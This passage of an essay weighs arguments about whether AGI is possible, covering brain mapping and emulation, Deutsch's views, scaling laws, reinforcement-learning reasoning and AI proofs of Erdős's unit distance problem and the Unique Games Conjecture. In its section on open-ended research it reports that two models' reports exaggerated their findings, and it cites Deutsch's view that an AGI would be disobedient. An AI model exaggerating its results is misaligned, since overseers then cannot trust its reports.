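- They removed each transistor in turn, as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors changed nothing, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected some games and not others. A careless researcher might announce a "Donkey Kong transistor", but each of these transistors does a simple job, such as helping to add.
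- They looked for transistors whose switching followed the brightness of the latest point on the screen. They found some with a strong relationship, but none of the five they examined had any direct role in setting the brightness.
- They averaged the activity in each region and found rhythms like those in brain recordings. The rhythms were by-products of the processing and revealed little about it.
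- They reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both are real features of the chip, but they don't explain how it runs a program.

None of this led to the account an engineering student learns, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. Jonas and Kording knew every connection in the chip and could record as much as they wanted, so missing data can't explain the failure.

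Jonas and Kording acknowledge that differences between brains and chips limit the comparison. They also recorded only while the games were starting up, and they note that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating one operation. A neuroscientist who suspected that part of the chip was an adder could find out by feeding it pairs of numbers. The research on moving dots similarly succeeded because the experimenters had a procedure in mind and could look for signs of it. The test is therefore evidence against collecting data in the hope that an explanation will emerge, but it is less informative about experiments designed around a good guess.

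The 6502 chip also shows that a system can be copied without being understood. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) recalls the biologist Yuri Lazebnik's question of whether a biologist could fix a radio. Brown's engineer traces the components and draws a circuit diagram, and then both understands the radio and can reproduce it. The 6502's diagram was enough to reproduce the chip, but the methods Jonas and Kording applied to it did not lead to an understanding of how it works.

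### What wiring maps contain

A wiring map, or connectome, records which neurons connect to which. To make one, researchers preserve a brain, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from slice to slice. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) surveys the results.

The first map of a nervous system's wiring, published in 1986, covered the millimetre-long worm *C. elegans*. The worm has 302 neurons by the traditional count, though Zanichelli and colleagues count 300. The map combined slices from five animals, contained about 5,000 chemical synapses, and took 15 years to trace by hand with coloured pens. Artificial intelligence now does most of the tracing, and the cost of mapping each neuron has fallen from about $16,500 to about $100.

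In September 2026, Google and the Janelia research campus published a map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date.

| Animal | Largest map | Share of the nervous system or brain |
|---|---|---|
| Worm | About 300 neurons | All of it |
| Fruit fly | About 166,700 neurons | All of the brain and nerve cord |
| Mouse | A cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses | About 0.2% of the brain |
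| Human | A cubic millimetre of cortex, with about 16,000 cells | About a millionth of the brain |

People have fully checked only 104 of the human neurons. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, and that checking the results by hand would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Better software has since reduced the need for checking by hand. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, the images of one human brain would take up at least two zettabytes, or two billion one-terabyte drives.

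Even a perfect map of a brain's connections leaves out much of what determines how the brain behaves. An electron microscope shows that two neurons touch, but reveals little about which chemicals pass between them, which receptors respond, or how easily each cell fires. The map also shows only one moment in the animal's life, so it doesn't reveal the rules by which connections change with experience.

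Signals also travel outside the wiring. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that can drift between cells that don't touch. In 2023 Francesco Randi and his colleagues switched on worm neurons one at a time with light and watched which others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the wiring map didn't predict, partly because of such molecules.

To fill these gaps, researchers need recordings from living brains. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons and about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain. They are usually too slow to catch individual spikes, the brief pulses most neurons use to signal.

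### How well the models behave

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only has to produce the right outputs, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes as the original. A language model trained on someone's diary can imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it will probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the real memory or report that there was none. An AGI needn't remember anyone's childhood, but it would need to handle unfamiliar situations, where Zanichelli and colleagues also expect such a model to fail.

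By their standard, nobody has emulated even the worm. The volunteer project OpenWorm, which began in 2011, has built a simulated worm that can crawl. In the version it described in 2018, signals passed from the neurons to the body but not back, and the worm couldn't find food by smell or learn. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm responds to its surroundings and moves in a realistic zigzag. Another group trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms, without using the wiring. The networks could predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds.

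Fly models have advanced further. Researchers have used the wiring of the whole adult brain to correctly predict how neurons respond during feeding and grooming. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected such a model to a simulated body. According to *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), an article on Nexithon Technologies' company website, the model has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, and the simulated fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae. It can't form memories, because nothing in the model changes its connections, so it lacks the ability that matters most to the definition of AGI.

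These results are better than a sceptic might have predicted from the gaps in the data. The fly's wiring evidently determines much of its behaviour, even in a model where each neuron just adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. But flies walk and groom without having to learn how, so these are the behaviours a fixed wiring map is most likely to reproduce.

Size is no longer the main obstacle to simulating a human brain. Engineers have run networks with nearly as many simplified neurons as a human brain, but without a human brain's connections, such a network shows only that the hardware can handle the scale. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which started in 2013 with about €1 billion over ten years, took up some of the goals of an earlier attempt to simulate a rodent brain. An essay on the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 says that several of the original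 goals "proved harder to reach than expected". The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* calls human brain emulation a matter of "when, not if", probably a few decades away. A newer project at Stanford would train a model of the human brain on five years of data, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether the project is feasible or useful.

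### Whether a complete list of parts would explain thinking

Physicalists agree that the brain's parts and their arrangement fix everything it does. In one sense, then, a complete map of the brain would contain the explanation of thinking, as people who expect a quick explanation often argue, but it doesn't follow that anyone could find it there. Jonas and Kording's data contained every fact about how the 6502 works, and their methods still missed the main ones.

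The worm is a weaker counterexample than people often suppose. Its wiring has been public for forty years, and nobody can fully explain its behaviour. But for most of that time researchers had incomplete data, because nobody had measured its peptides or the strengths of its connections. A complete set of measurements might lead to a good explanation of its 300 neurons fairly quickly. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and even with an exact copy of one, people might understand the copy little better than the original.

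Such a copy would still be valuable. The argument from emulation depends only on the copy. Experimenters could also stop the copy, alter one synapse and run it again, which they can't do with a living person.

### Whether people can build what they can't explain

The opposite inference runs from ignorance to impossibility:

1. Nobody understands how brains think.
2. People can't build what they don't understand.
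3. So people can't build a machine that thinks.

Even if both premises were true, the argument would show only that people can't build such a machine yet. Neuroscientists may understand the brain one day, and the argument gives no reason why they couldn't.

Premise 2 is also false as a general rule. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot worked out what limits an engine's efficiency. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane didn't discover how it relieves pain until 1971. The premise is more plausible for complicated devices such as jet airliners, whose designers relied on theories of airflow and metal fatigue. How much builders need to understand depends on the method they use.

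| Way to build a thinking machine | What the builders need | What they can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a brain | The physical details that affect thinking, measured in one brain | The procedure that the brain follows |
| Train a network | A measure of success, examples or practice, and a method of improvement | A theory of the brain, or of the finished network |
| Design a program from a theory | A procedure that solves the problem | The brain's own parts |

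In Marr's terms, builders who copy a brain start from its parts, while those who design a system start from the procedure it will follow. Builders who train a system only need to specify the problem well enough to tell better answers from worse ones, and training then finds a procedure.

Language models are the clearest example of a technology built without a theory of how people combine ideas, assign credit or store plans. Their artificial neural networks descend from the simplified neurons that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described in 1943, which fire when their inputs reach a threshold. But engineers trained the networks with backpropagation without knowing whether brains do anything like it, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* calls modern AI architectures "fundamentally different" from brains. The resulting programs hold conversations, write software and prove theorems,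 all of which people once expected to require an understanding of human thought.

An opponent can reply that these abilities fall short of general intelligence, and that the missing ones, such as learning continually from experience, are exactly those that neuroscientists can't explain. The two groups do overlap, but language models learned to produce grammatical sentences even though engineers couldn't explain how brains do it. The opponent would have to show that the remaining abilities, unlike grammar, can't be learned through training, and gaps in neuroscience alone don't establish that.

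Engineers who build a system without a theory still have to work out afterwards how it works. Jonas and Kording observe that the more complex artificial networks are opaque, so researchers now study them much as neuroscientists study brains. Unlike neuroscientists, they can record every unit, repeat any experiment exactly and change any connection. Jonas and Kording had the same advantages with the chip, which had only 3,510 transistors.

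## Whether thinking machines need a new kind of idea or more of the same

Engineers built language models without first working out how people think. They may be able to reach AGI in the same way, with larger models and longer training, or they may need something that nobody has thought of yet. People who say that AGI requires a qualitative advance, meaning a difference in kind and not just in amount, can have different things in mind:

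- a new method, which would run on ordinary computers but learn or search differently
- a new kind of hardware or body, such as living tissue or a robot that learns by handling objects
- a new theory of what thinking is, without which engineers wouldn't know what to build

A person can think AGI needs a new material, a new theory or a new method without thinking it needs the other two. Jaeger expects AGI, if it ever comes, to need living material. Deutsch thinks ordinary computers are enough but that we need a new theory. Most critics within AI research want a new method. All of them can accept that AGI is possible in principle.

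### Deutsch on creating explanations

Deutsch, who argued that the laws of physics make AGI possible, also thinks that researchers have gone about it in the wrong way. In the 2012 essay that the Oxford Martin School abridged, he called AGI a problem of philosophy, not of computer science or neurophysiology, and thought it plausible that only a single missing idea stood in the way. Deutsch, in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), gave his reasons at greater length. They amount to this argument:

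1. To think is to create new explanations. People do this by guessing and then criticising their guesses, as the philosopher Karl Popper described.
2. Engineers train a program by choosing a testable objective and rewarding progress towards it.
3. Nobody can say in advance what a good new explanation will look like, and thinkers revise their objectives as they go.
4. So engineers will have to stop training programs to meet an objective, and will first need to understand how people create explanations.

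One of his examples is a prehistoric person who watches someone cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling. To copy this usefully, the watcher has to guess that the other person is making a fire. Deutsch says that Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, can't supply the guess. The rule gives the probability of a hypothesis *H* after someone sees evidence *E*:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / P(E)

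If the watcher has considered only that the groove is a decoration or a place to sharpen a blade, the rule will shift belief between those two guesses but will never add the guess that it is for making fire.

That is true of a short list. But a learning program can search a range of hypotheses too large for anyone to write out, such as every possible setting of a large network, and the right guess may already be in that range. The difficulty is then to find it. Deutsch agrees that thinking is a search through a space of ideas too large to search exhaustively, but he denies that the search has a fixed objective.

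Step 4 doesn't follow from the others. Natural selection favoured only survival and reproduction, yet it produced people who create explanations and choose their own goals. So a process with a fixed criterion can produce a thinker that has no fixed criterion. Deutsch himself asks whether engineers could get an AGI to evolve from ape-like programs. He objects to trying this because it would cause vast suffering, but that doesn't show it would fail.

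In 2012 he also argued that the missing idea can't be very complicated. Humans can create explanations and apes can't, he wrote, so the difference must lie in the relatively few places where human and chimpanzee DNA differ. But some of those differences make the human brain larger, with roughly three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, so the small genetic difference is also consistent with the view that apes only needed more of what they already had.

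Deutsch insists that an AGI would be disobedient. In the TNO interview *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), he calls AI and AGI almost opposites, because a chess program must do what its makers built it to do, while an AGI could refuse to play or invent another game. A machine that never refuses could still learn whatever people can learn, so disobedience isn't part of AGI as usually defined. His requirement that an AGI be creative is harder to dismiss, because inventing explanations is one of the things people do.

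### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

In 1965 the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected to defining progress in AI as movement towards the final goal. By that standard, he remarked, the first man to climb a tree had made progress towards reaching the moon. The climber is closer to the moon, but he can climb no higher than the top of the tree, and going further takes a different method. Dreyfus thought the programs of his day would reach a similar limit because they followed explicit rules, whereas people rely on practised skills, a body and a sense of what matters.

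The comparison of AI progress to climbing a tree explains how progress can mislead, but it doesn't help anyone tell whether a particular method will stall before reaching general intelligence. A critic who thinks language models will stall should say where, and several have tried.

Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist and pioneer of neural networks, left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that develops "world models", which learn to predict how physical scenes change. He compares a language model with a child. The text used to train a large model comes to about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry perhaps two million bytes a second:

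16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> bytes

A small child has taken in as much data as the model, and nearly all of the child's data is about the physical world. LeCun concludes that text alone won't be enough. This comparison is a good reason to train machines on video, but the number of bytes can't be what matters most, because children born blind take in far less data and still grow up with general intelligence.

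François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He wants to combine neural networks with a search for short programs that explain a few examples. Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks need built-in machinery for handling symbols and rules. Chollet, Marcus and LeCun are mainly asking for new methods rather than the kind of philosophical breakthrough Deutsch describes, although LeCun's approach also needs a different kind of experience.

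### The case for scaling

Scaling means improving a model by making it larger or using more data or computation, while keeping the method much the same. The best-known argument for relying on computation is a short 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Sutton described a pattern that had repeated for seventy years. Researchers build their own understanding of a subject into a program, which helps for a while. Then a simpler program that relies on search or learning overtakes it as computers get faster. This happened in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He called the lesson bitter because researchers like to think that progress depends on their insights.

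*The New Associationism* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about psychology and treats the success of deep learning as vindicating statistical learning, which finds and uses patterns in data.

Sutton's lesson is to favour general methods that improve with more computation, and language models are only one such method. In 2025 he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that language models are the wrong starting point, because they learn to imitate what people write instead of learning from the results of their own actions. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would be consistent with his essay.

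Supporters of scaling can also point to measurements. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and his colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their average error in predicting text:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7/D<sup>0.28</sup>

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. The 1.69 is the error that would remain however large the model became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. For the model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the two fractions add up to about 0.25. A model with ten times as many of each would need about a hundred times the computation, and the fractions would add up to about 0.12, so the avoidable error would halve.

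Both sides can use this formula, because improvement is predictable and has no sudden end, but each step requires far more resources than the last. The formula also describes error in predicting text and doesn't specify what a model with a given error can do.

### When more is different

The American physicist Philip Anderson gave a general reason to expect new abilities from greater size. In *More Is Different* (1972), he accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws but argued that large collections of particles behave in ways that nobody would guess from a few. One of his examples is ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule with nitrogen at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. It turns itself inside out about 30 billion times a second, so on average it has no top or bottom. A sugar molecule obeys the same quantum laws but has many more atoms, and it keeps its left-handed or right-handed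 shape over any practical timescale.

Anderson's principle shows that a difference in amount can become a difference in kind, but not which differences in amount will. Adding sand to a pile, for example, only makes the pile larger.

In 2022 Jason Wei and his colleagues reported that language models seemed to acquire some abilities, such as multi-digit arithmetic, suddenly at a certain size. Rylan Schaeffer and his colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers had scored the tests. If a task takes *n* steps, and the model gets each one wrong with probability *e*, the chance of getting everything right is

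P = (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>

| Errors per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | almost never |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A model whose error rate falls steadily from 10% to 0.1% per step goes from almost never finishing a hundred-step task to usually finishing it. The underlying change is gradual, but it gives someone who needs the task done a new ability.

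LeCun had used the same formula against language models. He argued that because they produce one token after another, any constant error rate must ruin a long enough answer. The argument assumes that the model never notices its mistakes, but current models often go back and correct them. The error rate has also fallen. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how many hours a skilled person needs for the tasks that a model completes half the time. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives the figures up to the spring of 2026, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest one.

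| Year | Model | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | about 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 hours |
| Early 2026 | Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models | up to 27 hours |

The last figure comes from a new, harder set of tasks, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. Most of the tasks involve software, and success half the time is not good enough for many jobs. Still, Kinniment and colleagues find that task length now doubles about every 3.6 months. Even if language models can't lead to general intelligence, their progress was still speeding up at the end of 2026.

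### How much came from size

The table doesn't show whether the progress came from scaling, because the methods changed as well. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated that in the years up to 2023, better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, better methods would have been worth a nineteenfold increase in computation over the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that the computation itself rose nearly seventyfold over the same period, so both contributed, but scaling contributed more.

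The first version of Chollet's ARC test requires working out the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids. GPT-3 scored 0% on it in 2020, and the much larger GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 76%, or 88% with more computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the published practice puzzles, but Chollet, a long-standing critic of scaling, called the result a genuine breakthrough.

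Models like o3 learn to reason by reinforcement learning, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a version of the procedure in January 2025:

1. The model writes a group of answers to a mathematical problem, each with its working.
2. A simple program checks the final answers and gives 1 for a correct one and 0 for a wrong one.
3. Each answer gets a score, A = (r − m)/s, where *r* is its reward, *m* is the group's average reward and *s* is the standard deviation.
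4. Training makes the words in high-scoring answers more likely and the words in low-scoring answers less likely.

If four answers out of sixteen are correct, each correct one scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The model doesn't need to be shown examples of good reasoning. DeepSeek applied this training method to an existing model, and its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to over 70%. Because the model stayed the same size, this is a clean test of the effect of method apart from size.

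DeepSeek's result doesn't settle whether thinking machines need a new kind of idea. DeepSeek also tried the procedure on a much smaller model, which reached only 47%, so the new method depended on earlier scaling. And a group led by Yang Yue found in 2025 that ordinary models given hundreds of attempts at each problem solve at least as many problems as the versions trained to reason. Perhaps the training only made models do reliably what they could already do by luck. Even so, a model that solves a problem at the first attempt has an ability that is missing from one that needs hundreds of attempts and someone to pick out the right answer.

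Critics of scaling often cite a survey that a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported in March 2025. Of its 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. They answered when the best models could manage tasks of about an hour and before AI had solved any famous mathematical problem, so many might answer differently now. But the question was about current approaches, so if reasoning by reinforcement learning counts as a new approach, later progress doesn't show that they were wrong. So far the advances have come from new methods combined with great scale, on the usual kind of computer chip and without a new theory of thinking.

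### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced along a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a large square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found that a finer grid does better. If one unit is five times the spacing of the grid, each point away from the edge has twelve others at unit distance, because 5² = 3² + 4²: four of them lie straight along the grid and eight lie at a slant. That gives about 6*n* pairs. By choosing distances that split into squares in many ways, Erdős reached

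n<sup>1 + C/log log n</sup>

for some constant *C*. This grows only slightly faster than *n*, and he conjectured that nothing could do substantially better. For almost eighty years nearly everyone believed him.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved the conjecture. The company had not trained the model specifically for mathematics, and had tried it on a whole collection of Erdős's problems. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, a response by nine mathematicians, simplify the proof and explain where its ideas came from. In outline:

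1. Treat each point of Erdős's grid as a number *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. The grid has many unit distances because this number system has many fractions of length 1, such as (3 + 4i)/5.
2. Replace the system with a richer one, in which every number has *f* different lengths. Choose it so that a number with length 1 in one sense has length 1 in all of them.
3. Take the numbers whose lengths all fall below a fixed limit. There are at most a<sup>f</sup> of them, and at least b<sup>f</sup> pairs differ by a number of length 1, apart from a factor of two. The constants can be chosen so that *b* is larger than *a*.
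4. Let *f* grow without limit. The number of pairs then grows at least as fast as the number of points raised to the power log *b*/log *a*, which is greater than 1.
5. Each number is also a point in the plane, so plot the points.

The result is a series of ever larger arrangements of n points with at least n<sup>1 + δ</sup> unit distances, for a fixed positive δ. In the simplified proof δ is only about 6 × 10<sup>−38</sup>, but Will Sawin, one of the nine, improved it to 0.014. With 10<sup>100</sup> points, that would mean about 25 times as many unit distances as points.

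Step 4 was the surprising one. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one richer number system and take more and more numbers from it. Sawin shows that every such system gives the bound Erdős already had, so there was no apparent reason to expect a series of different systems to help. Jacob Tsimerman, who had looked for a counterexample himself, had thought of letting the systems grow but found the idea "very scary" because such attempts take a lot of time and often fail.

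The nine mathematicians disagree about how creative the proof is. Arul Shankar writes that AI models can now have "original ingenious ideas". Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they did studying the model's proof, but without the proof they would have had no reason to start. Thomas Bloom says the solution required someone to doubt Erdős, persist with number systems, and know the relevant theory, and few people did all three. MAA's *AI solves an 80 year old Erdos problem* similarly says that the model used known ideas but pursued the possibility that Erdős was wrong.

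Timothy Gowers suggests a way to measure this. Suppose an expert could reconstruct a proof in time *t* after receiving hints that take *k* binary digits to write down. The difficulty of the proof is then roughly

2<sup>k</sup> + t

because without the hints the expert would have to try all 2<sup>k</sup> possibilities. "Look for a counterexample" might cost a single digit, though it would be worth more here because so few people thought of it. Gowers guesses that the whole disproof needs a fairly short series of hints, shorter than some celebrated human proofs in the same field. He expects any remaining difference between human mathematicians and AI to be one of efficiency, and doubts that anyone will find a kind of mathematics that AI can't do at all.

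The argument is undoubtedly correct. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a version for the proof checker Lean that runs to 14,831 lines of code and takes only two older theorems as given.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

Another AI proof is harder to describe as a clever use of known ideas. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A unique game is a puzzle in which a player gives each point in a network one of *k* labels. Each link between two points has a rule by which the label at one end determines the label at the other.

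For example, suppose three points, A, B and C, are each labelled 0, 1 or 2, counting in a circle so that 0 follows 2. The rules are that A is one more than B, B is one more than C, and C is one more than A. The labels A = 2, B = 1 and C = 0 satisfy all three. If the last rule is changed to make C two more than A, no labelling can satisfy all three.

A player can easily find out whether every rule can be satisfied by guessing one label, following the links to get all the others, and trying a different first label if there is a contradiction. This method fails if even a few rules are wrong, because one bad link makes every label derived from it unreliable. The conjecture is that, with enough labels, it is NP-hard to tell a game in which a player could satisfy 99% of the rules from one in which nobody could satisfy even 1%. The same is conjectured for any other percentages, however close to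 100 and to 0. If the conjecture is true and P ≠ NP, no fast method can tell the two kinds of game apart.

The result also matters for problems beyond these puzzles, such as splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method from 1995 always gets at least 87.8% of the best possible number of links, and the conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee even slightly more.

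Proving such a statement requires inventing a translation that turns every instance of a problem already known to be hard into a unique game. Solvable instances must become games in which almost all the rules can be satisfied together, and unsolvable instances must become games in which almost none can. Mathematicians had looked for a suitable translation for more than twenty years. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the AI proof uses a completely new one.

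### Lovelace's objection

In 1843 Ada Lovelace, an English mathematician, published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She wrote that the engine had no claim to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing answered in 1950 that machines often surprised him. He also asked how anyone could be sure that their own original work hadn't grown out of what they had been taught.

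If Lovelace meant that a machine can do only what people already know how to do, she was right about the Analytical Engine but wrong about computers in general. Nobody at OpenAI knew how to disprove Erdős's conjecture, but people there knew how to train a model and give it the problem, much as a supervisor can set a student a problem the supervisor can't solve.

A modern version of the objection is that machines only recombine what people have written. The unit distance proof gives this some support, because most of its ingredients were already in print. Wood complains that the model did not cite closely related work, though the model was in some sense familiar with all of it. But much human originality also consists of combining ideas from separate fields, and a person who had found this proof would have become famous. The construction in the Unique Games proof is stronger evidence against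 the objection, if Moshkovitz is right about it. Critics could say that its parts must have come from somewhere, but by that standard no mathematician has originated anything.

These proofs make it harder to name a piece of mathematics that only a human could have found, but they don't refute Penrose's claim that no computer can match the whole of human mathematical understanding.

Lovelace's objection still holds in only one respect, which is that people chose the questions. Daniel Litt, another of the nine, points out that a human mathematician picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from working through lists of problems that people wrote. Gowers expects that AI will soon become good at asking questions and building theories too, but the disproof doesn't show that it will.

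### Where AI still does badly

A mathematical proof is easy to mark, and so is most software, since a computer can test whether it works. Reinforcement learning suits such tasks because a program can mark millions of attempts, which no one can do with business plans. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones, though they don't dismiss AI in general and call advanced AI a transformative technology. Deutsch's complaint about fixed objectives is also a practical problem here, because engineers have trouble training for success they can't define.

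Some evidence comes from testing AI agents as researchers. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment that gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors, who judged the results, rejected both. Two papers are a small sample, and authors may be especially strict about work on their own subject.

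*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' reports exaggerated their findings. Two newer models did better without fully succeeding, but they already knew about the human technique, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

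The difference between checkable and open-ended tasks can't fully explain this failure, because anyone can measure how much a training technique helps. Part of the reason may be that each idea about training needs an expensive experiment, whereas a wrong turn in a proof wastes only a little computation. A model working on training therefore can't make up for poor guesses by making many more of them. That would fit Deutsch's view that machines lack the ability to guess well. But the comparison sets a high standard. Epoch AI chose a human technique that had succeeded, out of the many that researchers try, and most researchers given the same assignment would probably fail too.

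Current models also fall short at ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own office. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its overall index of AI ability. But Kinniment and colleagues find that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. If there is a gap, it is between tasks on which models improve quickly and tasks on which they improve more slowly.

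### The argument that AGI is already here

Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that language models already have human-level intelligence. Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin is a computer scientist and Leon Bergen is a linguist, and all four were at the University of California San Diego. Their argument is roughly this:

1. People judge one another's intelligence by conversation and problem solving, without looking inside anyone's head.
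2. It would be unfair to demand more of a machine.
3. Language models converse as people do, solve problems at the level of a doctorate, and reach the gold-medal standard in olympiads.
4. This is more than people demand of one another.
5. So language models have general intelligence.

Erika Johnson, who summarised the article for the university, says the four sort the evidence into three levels. The first is ordinary conversation, and in a 2025 experiment at the same university judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second is expert performance. The third is revolutionary discovery, which the four don't require because few humans achieve it. They wrote before the proofs of May and October, which go some way towards the third level.

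Some critics reject premise 2. Maudlin's look-up table is one reason to ask how a machine gets its answers. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects that the argument takes functionalism for granted. This is a fair objection to the claim that models think, but a weaker one to the claim that they are AGIs, if an AGI is a machine that can learn and do what people can.

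Others say the evidence is of the wrong kind. Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that Chen and colleagues mistake high benchmark scores for real-world flexibility. In the related *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, the three acknowledge that models have solved open problems in mathematics but don't accept this as proof of general intelligence either. Landgrebe and Smith's criticisms of benchmarks support their view, as does Hong's test, in which the models with the best overall scores still fell short of an ordinary employee.

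In the comments at Daily Nous, Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues' definition seems to shift. They begin with a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but when critics mention tasks that need a body, Chen and colleagues call that requirement a human-centred bias. Will Conner suggested that general intelligence includes forming new goals in new situations. Chen and colleagues had already answered that an oracle could be intelligent even if it spoke only when asked a question. That answer works for intelligence in general, but an oracle isn't enough for people who want a machine to do a job and not just answer questions about it.

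Perhaps the question has no single answer. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply on a philosophy blog, treats human-level intelligence as a mix of abilities, so machines can have it in one sense and lack it in another. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) develops this idea and predicts that AI will keep combining superhuman results with mistakes few people would make, and that no single scale will show whether it is above or below the human level. The results from 2026 fit this prediction well, since the same generation of models settled famous conjectures but failed at office work.

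For anyone who defines AGI by learning, the most important dispute is over how much practice a machine needs. Chen and colleagues say that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took one year. Elisa Freschi replied that children learn a language from a tiny fraction of the text a language model needs. The chess comparison works for judging how well someone plays, but some tasks, such as learning a language with a few hundred speakers and no books, don't offer ten years' worth of examples.

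In 2024 Google tested something close to this. It gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar, a word list and about 400 translated sentences in Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. But a linguist had already lived among the speakers, worked out the grammar and written it down, which the machine would have to do itself in Smith-Ruiu's imaginary village.
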